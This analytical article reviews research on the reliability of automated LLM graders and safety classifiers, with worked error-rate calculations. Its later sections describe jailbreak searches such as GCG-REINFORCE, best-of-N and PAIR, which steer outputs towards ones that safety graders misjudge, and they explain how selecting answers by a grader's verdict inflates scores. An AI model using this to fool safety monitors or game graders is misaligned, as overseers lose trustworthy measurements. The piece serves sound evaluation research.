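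Calibration matters most to an evaluator who uses the probabilities themselves, for example to decide which answers a person should check. Adjustments to these probabilities carry over poorly to other datasets. Liu and colleagues used one dataset to fit temperature scaling, which uses a single number to make all of a grader's probabilities more or less extreme. For Llama Guard, this cut the calibration error on that dataset from 20.5% to 9.4%, but the average over all seven prompt datasets fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%.

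Afrin and Shihab fitted adjustments to graders' probabilities on one task and applied them to another, in 448 combinations of grader and tasks. Platt scaling, a common two-parameter method, made the probabilities worse than no adjustment in 34% of cases, and temperature scaling did so in 13%. Temperature scaling fitted on just 16 labelled answers from the new task made them worse in 9%. The difference between two tasks in the share of correct answers poorly predicted which adjustments would fail (a correlation of 0.25, with an interval that includes zero). Each test used only 24 answers, all from small models, so the averages are more reliable than any single result.

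The same problem appears outside text. *RoboJev* (2026), a grader that judges from images whether a robot completed a task, had a calibration error of 3% on a familiar robot and 15% in unfamiliar settings, where it often underestimated the chance of success.

### Language

Translation lets researchers change the language of an answer while keeping its content. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five graders reference answers to matching questions in 25 languages. All the answers were correct, so the share a grader passed is its sensitivity. GPT-4o passed 92% of answers to reading questions, 85% of answers to mathematics questions and 66% of summaries, so its sensitivity differed greatly between tasks, apart from any differences between languages.

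Fu and Liu report an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3 between languages and conclude that graders are not yet reliable across languages. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. But kappa can be very low when nearly all verdicts are the same, even if agreement is high. GPT-3.5 passed 98% of the reading answers with a kappa of 0.14, which works out to about 96% agreement between an average pair of languages. GPT-4o had a higher kappa on mathematics, 0.24, but lower agreement, about 80%. Consistency was worst in languages with little training data, such as Telugu. The test had no incorrect answers, so it can't show whether specificity changes with language, and a grader that passed everything would get a perfect score.

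Safety studies measure both kinds of error, but they differ on which one changes with language. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a guard model, missed little harm in any language group, but its smaller version wrongly flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, where its training data contained fewer harmful examples. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a study of implicit hate speech in eleven languages, describes a guard model that wrongly flagged 40% to 50% of harmless cases in ten of the languages. How much hate it caught varied more, and it caught the least in romanised Hindi and Arabic. An evaluator who measured only one of the two error rates could miss the effect of language.

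Answers can also be in the wrong language. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), a grader matched human labels on about 82% of answers in the language the user requested, 74% of those in another language and 70% of those that mixed languages.

A translated test is valid only if each example's true label is still correct after translation. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, translated 1,341 examples from Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, into Chinese, Malay and Tamil to test 13 safety systems. They had language experts write reference translations and check a sample of the results, because ordinary translation models often soften toxic text. If nobody noticed the softening, a grader that correctly called the softened version safe would appear to have missed harm.

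### When people disagree too

A grader can also look worse on a subject because the human labels are less certain there. Suppose its sensitivity and specificity are both 95% on two subjects, and half the answers are correct in each. If annotators mislabel a share e of answers, and their mistakes are unrelated to the grader's, the audit will measure a sensitivity of

(1 − e)·q1 + e·(1 − q0)

With 2% of labels wrong in the first subject, the measured sensitivity is 93%. With 10% wrong in the second, it is 86%, although the grader is just as good. Comparing two annotators' labels helps to identify the cause, since they would agree on 96% of answers in the first subject and 82% in the second. If the measured sensitivity in the second subject were 70%, label errors of this kind could not explain it.

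*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which two or more physicians judged whether an AI answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases overall, and on 19% to 30% depending on the theme. Disagreement rates did not differ clearly between any two of the 26 medical specialties. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good or bad answers and disagreed on borderline ones, where automated graders probably make more mistakes too. If so, human and grader mistakes are related, and the formula above is only approximate.

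Disagreement among human graders can also depend on which model wrote the answers. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of medical answers in Chinese, two groups of physicians had low agreement on 5% to 7% of cases for the three models they agreed on most. The figure was about 28% for Kimi K2.5 and 29% for Claude Opus 4.6. An automated grader could therefore seem to get worse on a new model's answers partly because physicians find them harder to judge.

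To separate grader error from human disagreement, an evaluator can compare the grader's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, did this with five graders and 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages, each rated by three people. The average correlations were:

| Criterion | Between two people | Between a grader and a person |
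|---|---|---|
| Task quality (has checkable requirements) | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Hallucinations | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.21 |

People agree with each other about a quarter less on the other two criteria than on the checkable one. Agreement between automated graders and people falls by 43% and 50%, so human disagreement explains only part of the drop.

Comparing graders with people is fair only if both are measured against the same target. An average of several ratings is less noisy than a single rating and therefore easier to match. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared graders with the average of three raters, the correlation for task quality rose from 0.42 to 0.52, which would have made the graders look better than people. Similarly, in *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, two experts had a kappa of 0.40 with each other on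 one measure, while graders scored 0.63 to 0.65 against the experts' average. The study warns against concluding from this that graders outperform experts. The choice of target can matter even more. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a grader that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of cases but with the majority of experts on only 51%.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran the same graders on nine sets of human-labelled material. Most of the sets use rating scales, so they don't give a sensitivity and specificity, and raw accuracy is hard to compare between scales with different numbers of levels. Comparing a grader's accuracy with a human rater's is more informative. A human rater matched the rounded average of the other raters 51% of the time on essays by English learners and 55% of the time on long answers to everyday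 questions. Although human agreement was similar on the two sets, Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the human label on 30% of the essay ratings and 67% of the long-answer ratings.

The essay result looks like a real grader error. Human raters put 36% of their essay ratings in the top two levels, while none of the three main LLM graders put more than about 4% there. But the human raters had the benchmark's own instructions and the LLM graders had a rewritten version, so part of the strictness may come from conventions the LLM graders weren't told about. The good result on long answers is also less impressive, because a rule that considers only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer gets 68%.

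The evaluator can't use the old error rates even if human disagreement explains all of the measured change. The Rogan-Gladen correction requires the grader's error rates against whatever labels define the true score, and those rates have changed.

### Where graders held up

Many changes of subject or language make graders only slightly less reliable. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), graders decided whether a model had complied with a request for misinformation or refused it. They matched human labels on more than 85% of responses in most languages, with Igbo the main exception. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that graders' agreement with each other on whether a response was a refusal was fairly stable across languages, but their agreement on cultural sensitivity was weak.

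Expert subjects need not be a problem either. *PRBench* (2025) had graders and experts check answers to professional questions against detailed lists of criteria. Two of the three graders agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other (kappa of about 0.60 and 0.59 respectively). *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tested general-purpose models on eight tasks, from spotting personal information to checking facts against a reference. The best model, GPT-4o, had an average F1 score of 0.96. Specialised safety graders did much worse outside the tasks they were built for, and ShieldGemma was close to random guessing. The test had only 534 items, and because it used one annotator, it can't show how much people would have disagreed.

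Most of these cases have in common that the grader looks for something specific in the text, such as a refusal or a listed fact. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) supports this explanation. Graders' ratings carried over between three areas of counselling when the criteria described observable behaviour, but not when they quoted items such as empathy from a rating scale. Even with the most consistent criteria, though, the ratings were not accurate, and their correlations with expert ratings were only 0.33 to 0.39.

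Most of this evidence is about agreement, which can stay the same while sensitivity and specificity move in opposite directions. Eiras and colleagues, however, report both kinds of error for LLaMA Guard 3. It missed 2% to 4% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged 12% to 18% of the harmless ones across the original text and all three rewritten styles.

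## Harder questions and stronger models

Evaluators often most need a grader for the workloads that their old audit represents least well. They want to score a newer model, often on harder questions because it gets nearly all of the old ones right. Harder questions mainly lower the grader's sensitivity, so it fails more of the correct answers, while stronger models mainly lower its specificity, so it passes more of the incorrect ones.

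### Fifteen models grading one another

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence. The study used 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, and had each model both answer questions and grade answers. The questions came from 12 benchmarks and consisted of 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and 901 on reasoning in ordinary language. The graders received each question and answer but no answer key, and wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

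Each model answered each question 64 times, and a question's difficulty was measured by the share of correct attempts, averaged across models. The graders received eight answers from each set of 64, four correct and four incorrect where possible. This gave enough answers of both kinds to measure sensitivity and specificity separately.

Zhou and colleagues split the questions into four equal groups by difficulty. Sensitivity rose steadily from the hardest group to the easiest, while specificity had no clear trend. The difference can be large. According to Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies of grader errors, the experiment's graders failed 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest group and 0.6% in the easiest. (These figures appear to describe GPT-4o alone.)

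The strength of the model being graded had a different effect. Graders passed slightly more of the correct answers from stronger models, but also many more of the incorrect ones. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B failed 68% of the incorrect answers from Llama-3.1-8B and only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The pattern appeared in all three subject areas and for nearly every grader. Murad and colleagues found a similar pattern in medical tests, where sensitivity was higher and specificity lower when the disease was more common.

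Suppose an evaluator audits Qwen2.5-72B as a grader on Llama-3.1-8B's answers and finds a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 68%. The evaluator then uses the grader on Qwen3-32B, whose true score is 80%. If sensitivity stays at 95% on the new answers but specificity is 17%, the grader rightly passes 76% of all answers and wrongly passes 16.6%, for a pass rate of 92.6%. The Rogan-Gladen correction with the audited rates raises the estimated score to 96%.

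Harder questions have the opposite effect and make the corrected score too low. If specificity is 75% throughout and sensitivity falls from 99.4% on the easiest questions to 51% on the hardest, a model with a true score of 40% on the hardest questions has a pass rate of 35%. Correcting that pass rate with the sensitivity and specificity from the easiest questions gives 14%. When a stronger model answers harder questions, the corrected score may be about right only because the two errors cancel.

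An evaluator can estimate difficulty without human labels. Zhou and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B answer each question eight times and measured how much its answers varied, from 0 if all eight agreed to 1 if all differed. Sensitivity varied with this estimate much as it did with the measured difficulty. An evaluator could therefore measure sensitivity separately for easy and hard questions. Grouping questions this way does not solve the problem of a stronger model, because an old audit contains none of the new model's answers.

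### Why the two error rates move differently

A grader without an answer key often solves the question itself and compares its result with the answer it is grading. In one problem from the experiment, Bob and Alice each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The chance that the bags end up with the same contents is 1/3, and Qwen2.5-3B answered 1/3. GPT-4o, as the grader, calculated 1/5 and marked the correct answer wrong.

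To see how common this was, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's grading. On hard questions, GPT-4.1-mini found a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution in 39.1% of the cases where GPT-4o had marked a correct answer wrong. The remaining cases either had other causes or contained mistakes that GPT-4.1-mini missed.

Comparing answers in this way can make a grader worse than chance. If a question has three options and the grader always picks a wrong one, it fails every correct answer, so its sensitivity is 0%. An incorrect answer must be one of the two wrong options, so it matches the grader's choice and passes about half the time. Specificity is therefore about 50%, and Youden's J is about −0.5. Zhou and colleagues use this to explain why graders did worse than chance on the hardest reasoning questions.

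Weaker models' mistakes are easier to spot without solving the question, because their answers contradict themselves, contain arithmetic slips or stop before reaching a conclusion. Across 98,782 incorrect answers, GPT-4.1-mini found these errors less often in answers from stronger models. A strong model is more likely to overlook a case early and then reason consistently from there.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) tested the role of plausibility more directly, by measuring how well the model Gemma 3 27B separated wrong answers to trivia questions from right ones. The measure was d′, the distance between the two groups in standard deviations. It was 2.57 for the most plausible wrong answers, 3.07 for less plausible ones and 5.08 for unrelated ones. These values correspond to about 90%, 94% and 99% correct verdicts for a grader with no leaning towards either verdict.

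### Question difficulty and wrong answer keys

Strong models mostly fail on hard questions, so their errors might be hard to catch because of the questions and not because of the models. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by keeping only questions that every model had answered incorrectly at least once. They then drew one incorrect answer per model for each question, repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results, so the fall from 68% to 17% is based on answers to the same questions. But even the best models sometimes get these questions wrong, and in a real workload each model's errors would come from a different set of questions. The 17% is therefore unsuitable for use in a correction for Qwen3-32B.

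Wrong answer keys are a more serious problem. If the key is wrong, a correct answer counts as incorrect, and a grader that passes it appears to have made a mistake. Strong models give more of these correct answers, so wrong keys lower the grader's measured specificity most on their answers. Keeping only questions that every model missed makes this worse, because a question with a wrong key easily meets that condition. Zhou and colleagues used several programs and two language models to recognise correct answers in unexpected formats, but those checks assumed the key was right. Strong models' answers contain few surface errors, but this doesn't rule out wrong keys, since correct answers would also contain few.

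In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) re-examined 15 older benchmarks and traced more than half of model failures on most of them to faulty questions or labels. They estimated that about 5% of questions are flawed in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that Zhou and colleagues also used.

Suppose a share w of a model's apparent errors are really correct answers. The measured specificity is then

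(1 − w)·q0 + w·(1 − q1)

At a sensitivity of 95%, the grader's true specificity would be 29%, rather than the measured 17%, if half of the Qwen3-32B answers counted as wrong were actually correct. To explain the whole fall from 68%, about 81% of those answers would have to be correct.

Shares that high occur with the strongest models. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine 152 apparent errors by GPT-5.6-Sol on three public sets of physics problems, and only four were real errors. On one of the sets, UGPhysics, flawed questions or keys accounted for 18 of 22 cases. But the physicists examined only questions on which every attempt had been marked wrong, and wrong keys are concentrated among those questions. Qwen3-32B is also much weaker than GPT-5.6-Sol and makes more real errors. Wrong keys probably exaggerate the fall that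 Zhou and colleagues measured but are unlikely to account for all of it.

*HALLMARK* (2026), a test of graders that look for false citations, offers some evidence that depends less on answer keys. Citations invented by a language model were the hardest to catch. Three graders detected 66% to 73% of them, compared with 92% to 100% of the citations designed to deceive graders. This supports the idea that plausible mistakes by capable models are hard to detect, though the test compares sources of errors rather than stronger and weaker models.

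### Newer models and exceptions

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, repeated part of the comparison with newer models. They used GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to grade seven models on samples of 200 questions. Each grader first judged the bare answer, then judged it again with the model's explanation. The results list incorrect answers separately according to whether the first verdict was right. The specificity of the second verdict lies somewhere between the figures for the two groups, which gives these ranges:

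| Graded model | MMLU (academic subjects) | MATH500 (competition mathematics) | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33–66% | 62–80% | 30–72% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 48–84% | 71–91% | 40–83% |
| Qwen3 | 43–57% | 0–18% | 60–79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5–28% | 1–29% | 10–40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17–35% | 78–81% | 18–55% |
| Grok-4 | 7–20% | 52–73% | 7–28% |

The MMLU column is the best evidence that stronger models' errors are harder to catch. Grok-4 gave about 57 incorrect answers there and DeepSeek-V3 about 33, and graders missed most of them. On MATH500, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3 each gave only three or four incorrect answers. Qwen3 made only about four apparent errors on GSM8K, so the dramatic results there are weak evidence. At the rate Vendrow and colleagues found, about ten of the 200 questions would be flawed, so all four could be correct answers marked wrong because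 of a bad question or key. The models' errors also came from different questions, so this comparison does not control for difficulty as Zhou and colleagues did.

The table also contains exceptions. Llama 4 Maverick got 90% of the MATH500 questions right, twice as many as Llama 3.1 8B, and graders caught its errors at least as easily as the smaller model's. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3's errors were probably easier to catch than those of Llama 3.1 8B.

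How a model improves also seems to matter. Zhu and colleagues found that training Tulu 3.1 8B on example answers raised its GSM8K accuracy from 32% to 66% but barely moved the range for specificity, from 70–90% to 72–87%. Further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers raised accuracy to 82%, and specificity fell to 60–82%. The researchers suggest that preference training makes wrong explanations more fluent. So a model's higher score alone is a poor guide to how much a grader's specificity will change.

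Graders trained for the task have trouble with newer models too. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) trained graders on answers from one generation of models and tested them on answers from others. Most had more difficulty with answers from newer models than with answers from older ones, and all lost some accuracy on questions they hadn't been trained on. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) tried three cheaper models for checking mathematical proofs, and stopped using language models to judge correctness after finding them either too inaccurate or significantly biased in favour of certain models.

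### Better graders, answer keys and tools

A more capable grader helps most on questions of medium difficulty. Zhou and colleagues found that grading on these questions improved almost in proportion to the grader's ability to solve them. On hard mathematics problems, the average of sensitivity and specificity levelled off at around 65% (a J of 0.30). The effect of the graded model's strength remained when they used a 235-billion-parameter grader or changed the prompt. Graders that reasoned at length before answering also had lower specificity when grading stronger models, though the fall seems to have been less steep.

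A grader with an answer key does not need to solve the question, but it makes different errors. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based programs that compare answers with a key rarely pass a wrong answer. On average, though, they recognise only 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics and 35% to 58% in general science. Language models that grade with a key are more likely to pass wrong answers. In one test on MATH500, such a grader passed 33.6% of the incorrect answers and failed 16.2% of the correct ones. Even with a key, accuracy fell on hard items, by about 20 points for general-purpose models and 8 points for the best systems.

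These errors can also make a grader's sensitivity very different for two equally strong models. PHYBench, one of the physics sets Ansari and colleagues examined, uses a program that compares a formula's form with that of the answer key. It gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6·P/18. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 26.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.5%. After physicists removed flawed questions and the researchers switched to a language-model grader, both models scored about 90%. If the original program passed few wrong answers, it accepted roughly a third of GPT-5.6-Sol's correct answers and half of Gemini's.

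Some graders use tools to check an answer instead of reading it. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested programs that 19 current models, including GPT-6 Astra, wrote to check the work of AI agents. Specificity ranged from 79% to 96%, but sensitivity ranged from only 21% to 70%. Average sensitivity was 79% when the programs checked which tools an agent had called, and 28% when they checked the state of a system after the agent had finished. These checkers mostly err by failing valid work, whereas the problem with grading strong models' answers to mathematics questions is that wrong answers pass, so an evaluator who switched to these checkers would need a new audit.

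Proofs are harder to grade because checking a final answer cannot show that a proof is correct. *LemmaBench* (2026) tested models on recent research-level mathematics. Experts reviewed 44 proofs that a language-model grader had passed and judged 67% to 83% of them correct, depending on which model wrote them. These percentages measure the grader's precision, which depends on the share of all the proofs graded that were correct, so they do not by themselves show that its specificity was low.

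The best grader on one set of proofs may not be the best on another. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best cheap graders agreed with human pass/fail verdicts as well as leading models did, at 1% to 10% of the cost. It recommends no single grader because the graders' ranking changed between samples and benchmarks.

Sometimes a stronger model's correct answers become harder to grade too. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of university-level proofs, included some false statements. When strong models noticed this and gave a counterexample, graders deducted marks for not following the instructions. For one false statement in algebra, nearly every leading grader gave 0.9 out of 1 to invented proofs that human markers had given zero.

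### Errors shared by grader and graded model

A grader may pass a mistake because it would have made the same one. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared how 37 models graded their own answers, answers from models in the same family (such as Qwen3) and answers from other families on nine benchmarks. Models that were better at solving the questions passed more wrong answers when grading themselves or their family, but slightly fewer when grading other families. Graders were also more likely to pass wrong answers from models whose solutions were similar to their own, even across families. The researchers measured similarity by converting solutions into numerical vectors and comparing their directions.

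Preference for similar answers is only one possible explanation. When a stronger model grades itself, it is also grading a stronger model, whose remaining errors are harder for any grader to catch. Lu and colleagues also point out that a model that has already checked its work may have little to gain from checking it again. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96% and 73% of their answers, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The correlations with similarity also don't control for the graded model's strength, and strong models from different families may write similar solutions.

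A fairer test has two models grade the same answers by both of them. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) provides one such comparison, giving the accuracy of each grader's verdicts:

| Grader | Proofs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proofs written by o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 89% |
| o3 | 92% | 81% |

o3 and Gemini are equally accurate when grading Gemini's proofs, but o3 is 8 points less accurate than Gemini when grading o3's proofs. The difficulty of o3's proofs cannot explain that gap, because Gemini graded them well. Gemini's accuracy does not fall behind in the same way on its own proofs, so the effect varies between models. Accuracy also combines both kinds of error, so these figures alone do not show that o3 was too lenient.

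Shared errors limit what an evaluator gains by grading an answer several times. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyses systems that run several checks and accept an answer only if it passes all of them. Suppose that half of the answers are correct, and the grader passes every correct answer and has a specificity of 70%. One check then gives a precision of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3), or 77%. If a second check were independent of the first, a wrong answer would have a 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 probability of passing both, and precision would rise to 92%.

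But some wrong answers pass more easily than others, and those that survive the first check are more likely to survive the second. Han describes this with a correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer. With a correlation of 0.3, the probability of passing both checks is

0.09 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.153

and precision is 87%. The gap in failure rates grows with the number of checks:

| Checks passed | Precision if independent | Precision with a correlation of 0.3 |
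|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

If a tenth of the wrong answers pass every check, precision cannot exceed 91%, however many checks the evaluator adds. Extra checks can also lower precision when the grader sometimes fails correct answers. In one of Han's examples, precision peaks at 79% after five checks and drops to 62% after 20, because repeated checking removes correct answers faster than the most convincing wrong ones.

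These results come from theory and simulated data, but tests of real models suggest that shared errors are common. Han cites Tsui (2025), in which 14 open models failed to correct an average of 64.5% of their own errors, although they caught the same errors when someone else presented them. Han also cites Kohli (2026), who found nine leading graders from seven families gave only about as much information as two independent ones. So using a grader from another family helps, but doesn't make the errors independent.

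Han concludes that an evaluator should measure how often a grader passes wrong answers using the graded model's own mistakes, not planted errors or another model's mistakes. Two verdicts on each of those mistakes are enough to estimate the correlation. But repeated verdicts can't replace human labels, because the evaluator must first know which of the graded model's answers are wrong.

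## Answers selected or optimised to pass the grader

Every error rate so far has described answers produced without using the grader's verdicts. Sometimes those verdicts affect which answers end up in the workload. A company may generate several answers to each question and keep one that passes, or train a model to produce more answers like the ones that passed. Answers that the grader passed by mistake then make up a larger share of the workload than they would have otherwise.

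### Many attempts at the same question

Suppose a safety grader wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses. A tester sends a model the same harmful request 100 times and counts the attack as a success if the grader flags any response. If all 100 responses are harmless and the grader's mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87%

A grader that clears 98% of harmless responses has an 18% chance of wrongly flagging at least one in 10 attempts, and is practically certain to do so in 1,000. With 100 attempts per request, it clears all the responses only 13% of the time, so it reports a success for the other 87% of requests. A test on 200 requests would report about 173 successes even if every response were harmless. Correcting the score with the error rates for single responses makes it worse. If the grader catches 95% of harmful responses, the Rogan-Gladen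 correction turns 87% into (0.87 − 0.02)/(0.95 − 0.02), or 91%, when the true rate is 0%.

An error rate of 2% is realistic. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,040 responses to harmful requests, and Llama Guard 3 had wrongly flagged 20 of the 992 harmless ones. But the independence assumption is doubtful. In the same data, OpenAI's moderation service wrongly flagged 34 responses from one model, and 32 of them appear to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. If false flags cluster on certain requests, fewer requests get one than independence would predict. In the extreme case, 2% of requests always draw a false flag and the rest never do, so 100 attempts at a request are no more likely to produce one than a single attempt. The error rate for batches therefore can't be calculated from the error rate for single responses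 alone.

An attack's success rate is the share of requests on which it works. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of these rates use measurements that aren't comparable. This mistake is easy to make when comparing a method that gets one attempt with one that gets thousands.

Selection distorts ordinary scores too. The company's grader from earlier passes 95% of correct answers and 25% of incorrect ones, and the new model gets 30% of its answers right. Suppose the company lets the model answer each question several times and submits the first answer that passes, or the last one if none does. If every attempt has the same independent 30% chance of being correct, the results are:

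| Attempts allowed | Pass rate | Truly correct | Rogan-Gladen with audited rates | Specificity on submitted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 30% | 30% | 75% |
| 3 | 84% | 53% | 85% | 32% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 62% | 107% | 0.5% |

With more attempts, the submitted answers improve, but the pass rate rises much faster. Specificity falls sharply because most wrong answers that fail are replaced, while those that pass are submitted. The corrected score is impossible with ten attempts but looks plausible with three. More attempts cannot raise the true score above 62%, the grader's precision on this model's answers. If the model can't answer a question at all, at least one of ten attempts will still pass 94% of the time.

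### A test of safety graders on selected outputs

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), published in March 2026, examines what happens to safety graders under this kind of pressure. The researchers drew 100 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400, and put them to four open models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B. They used five ways of eliciting harmful outputs, which involve a grader to different degrees:

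- Direct requests, repeated to get several outputs, need no grader.
- GCG, an automated search over the wording of a request, doesn't need one either.
- GCG-REINFORCE is a version of GCG that steers its search with a grader's scores.
- Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 slightly varied attempts and keeps the output that a grader rates most harmful.
- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly. (The paper describes PAIR once as using a grader's feedback and once as working without it.)

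These methods search for a high score, and any fooling of the grader is a side effect, whereas Eiras and colleagues deliberately added misleading text to responses.

The StrongREJECT grader screened all the outputs, and people scored 6,642 of those it flagged from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A score of 3 or more counted as harmful, even if the instructions in the output wouldn't work.

Some of the paper's numbers conflict. It gives the total as 6,642 in some places and 6,442 in another, but its two batches of labels, 2,370 and 4,272, add up to 6,642. It reports 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, although 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The percentages must be swapped, because the paper also notes that the number of outputs falls as the score rises from 1 to 5, so the three harmful scores can make up at most 60% of the total. This means only about one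 in five of the labelled flags from StrongREJECT was right, and the set was unbalanced, although the paper calls it "relatively balanced".

The researchers then tested four other graders on these outputs. To keep the mix from affecting accuracy, they used subsets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs for each combination of model and method. Guessing would score 50% there, and Youden's J is twice the accuracy minus 1:

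| Grader | Accuracy | Youden's J | Accuracy when the other three were all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 59% | 0.18 | 30% |
| JailJudge | 56% | 0.12 | 18% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54% | 0.08 | 17% |
| AegisGuard | 51% | 0.02 | 23% |

The HarmBench classifier correctly graded 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs from direct requests and 58% of Gemma 3 27B's. Smaller models' outputs were slightly harder to grade on average.

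A different cut-off between harmful and harmless would not have made the graders reliable. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a grader scores a randomly chosen harmful output higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it doesn't depend on the cut-off, and random scoring would give 0.5. For JailJudge on Llama 3.1 8B's outputs, the AUROC ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG. GCG-REINFORCE differs from GCG mainly in using feedback from a grader. The gap is what one would expect if that feedback led the search towards outputs that graders misjudge, but this is a single comparison on one model.

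On several requests, the graders were almost unanimous and consistently wrong, so their agreement did not guarantee that they were correct. The last column of the table also shows that their mistakes were not independent. If they were, each grader would be as accurate on those outputs as on the rest. Wrong human labels probably account for some of these shared errors, because a wrong label makes every grader look mistaken at once. They are unlikely to explain most of them, though, since the researchers reviewed 90 labelling assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

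To estimate how false flags affected attack success rates, the researchers multiplied each rate by the grader's precision. For Gemma 3 1B, best-of-N had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it. The correction is rough because it ignores how many outputs were flagged for each request. If 22% of flags are right, a request with one flagged output has a 22% chance of being a real success. A request with ten has a 92% chance if the errors are independent, so multiplying by 22% would understate the attack's success rate. The paper makes a similar calculation and advises testers to collect several flagged outputs per request before counting a success.

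### What the coin-flip result covers

The paper's headline finding, that safety graders do little better than a coin flip in adversarial tests, applies only to outputs that StrongREJECT had already flagged. The researchers labelled only these outputs to save money, since most attempts end in an obvious refusal. An audit that labels only outputs given one verdict cannot show how a grader performs on the rest.

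An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a search produces 10,000 outputs, of which 300 are harmful. A first grader flags 90% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones, so 22% of its flags are right. A second grader makes many of the same mistakes:

| | Harmful outputs flagged by the second grader | Harmless outputs flagged by the second grader |
|---|---|---|
| First grader had flagged | 189 of 270 (70%) | 582 of 970 (60%) |
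| First grader had not flagged | 9 of 30 (30%) | 87 of 8,730 (1%) |
| All outputs | 198 of 300 (66%) | 669 of 9,700 (7%) |

If harmful and harmless outputs count equally, the second grader's accuracy is 55% (J = 0.10) on the outputs the first grader flagged and 80% (J = 0.59) on all outputs. Both pairs of figures are correct, but only the second could be used in a correction for the whole workload.

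Wan and colleagues labelled every response, not only the flagged ones, so their results allow a real comparison. They ran the GCG attack on two older Llama models with 520 harmful requests, and 48 of the 1,040 responses were harmful. Two of their graders also appear in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Llama Guard 3 caught 45 of the 48 harmful responses and cleared 98% of the harmless ones. Those two rates average 96%, compared with 54% in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The HarmBench classifier caught only 27 of the harmful responses but cleared 99% of the harmless ones. Its average was 78%, compared with 59% in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

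The same data show how selection alone lowers accuracy. The eight graders unanimously rejected 918 responses, unanimously accepted 10, and disagreed on 112. Llama Guard 3 was right on 98% of all responses, but the published counts imply that it was right on only 80% to 86% of those 112.

That is still far above 54%, so selection may not be the whole explanation. Wan and colleagues' labels come from one annotator, who counted fake news as harmful only if it could cause harm, whereas *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted any compliance. Llama Guard 3's 94% detection rate is also based on 48 harmful responses, so its 95% interval runs from 83% to 98%.

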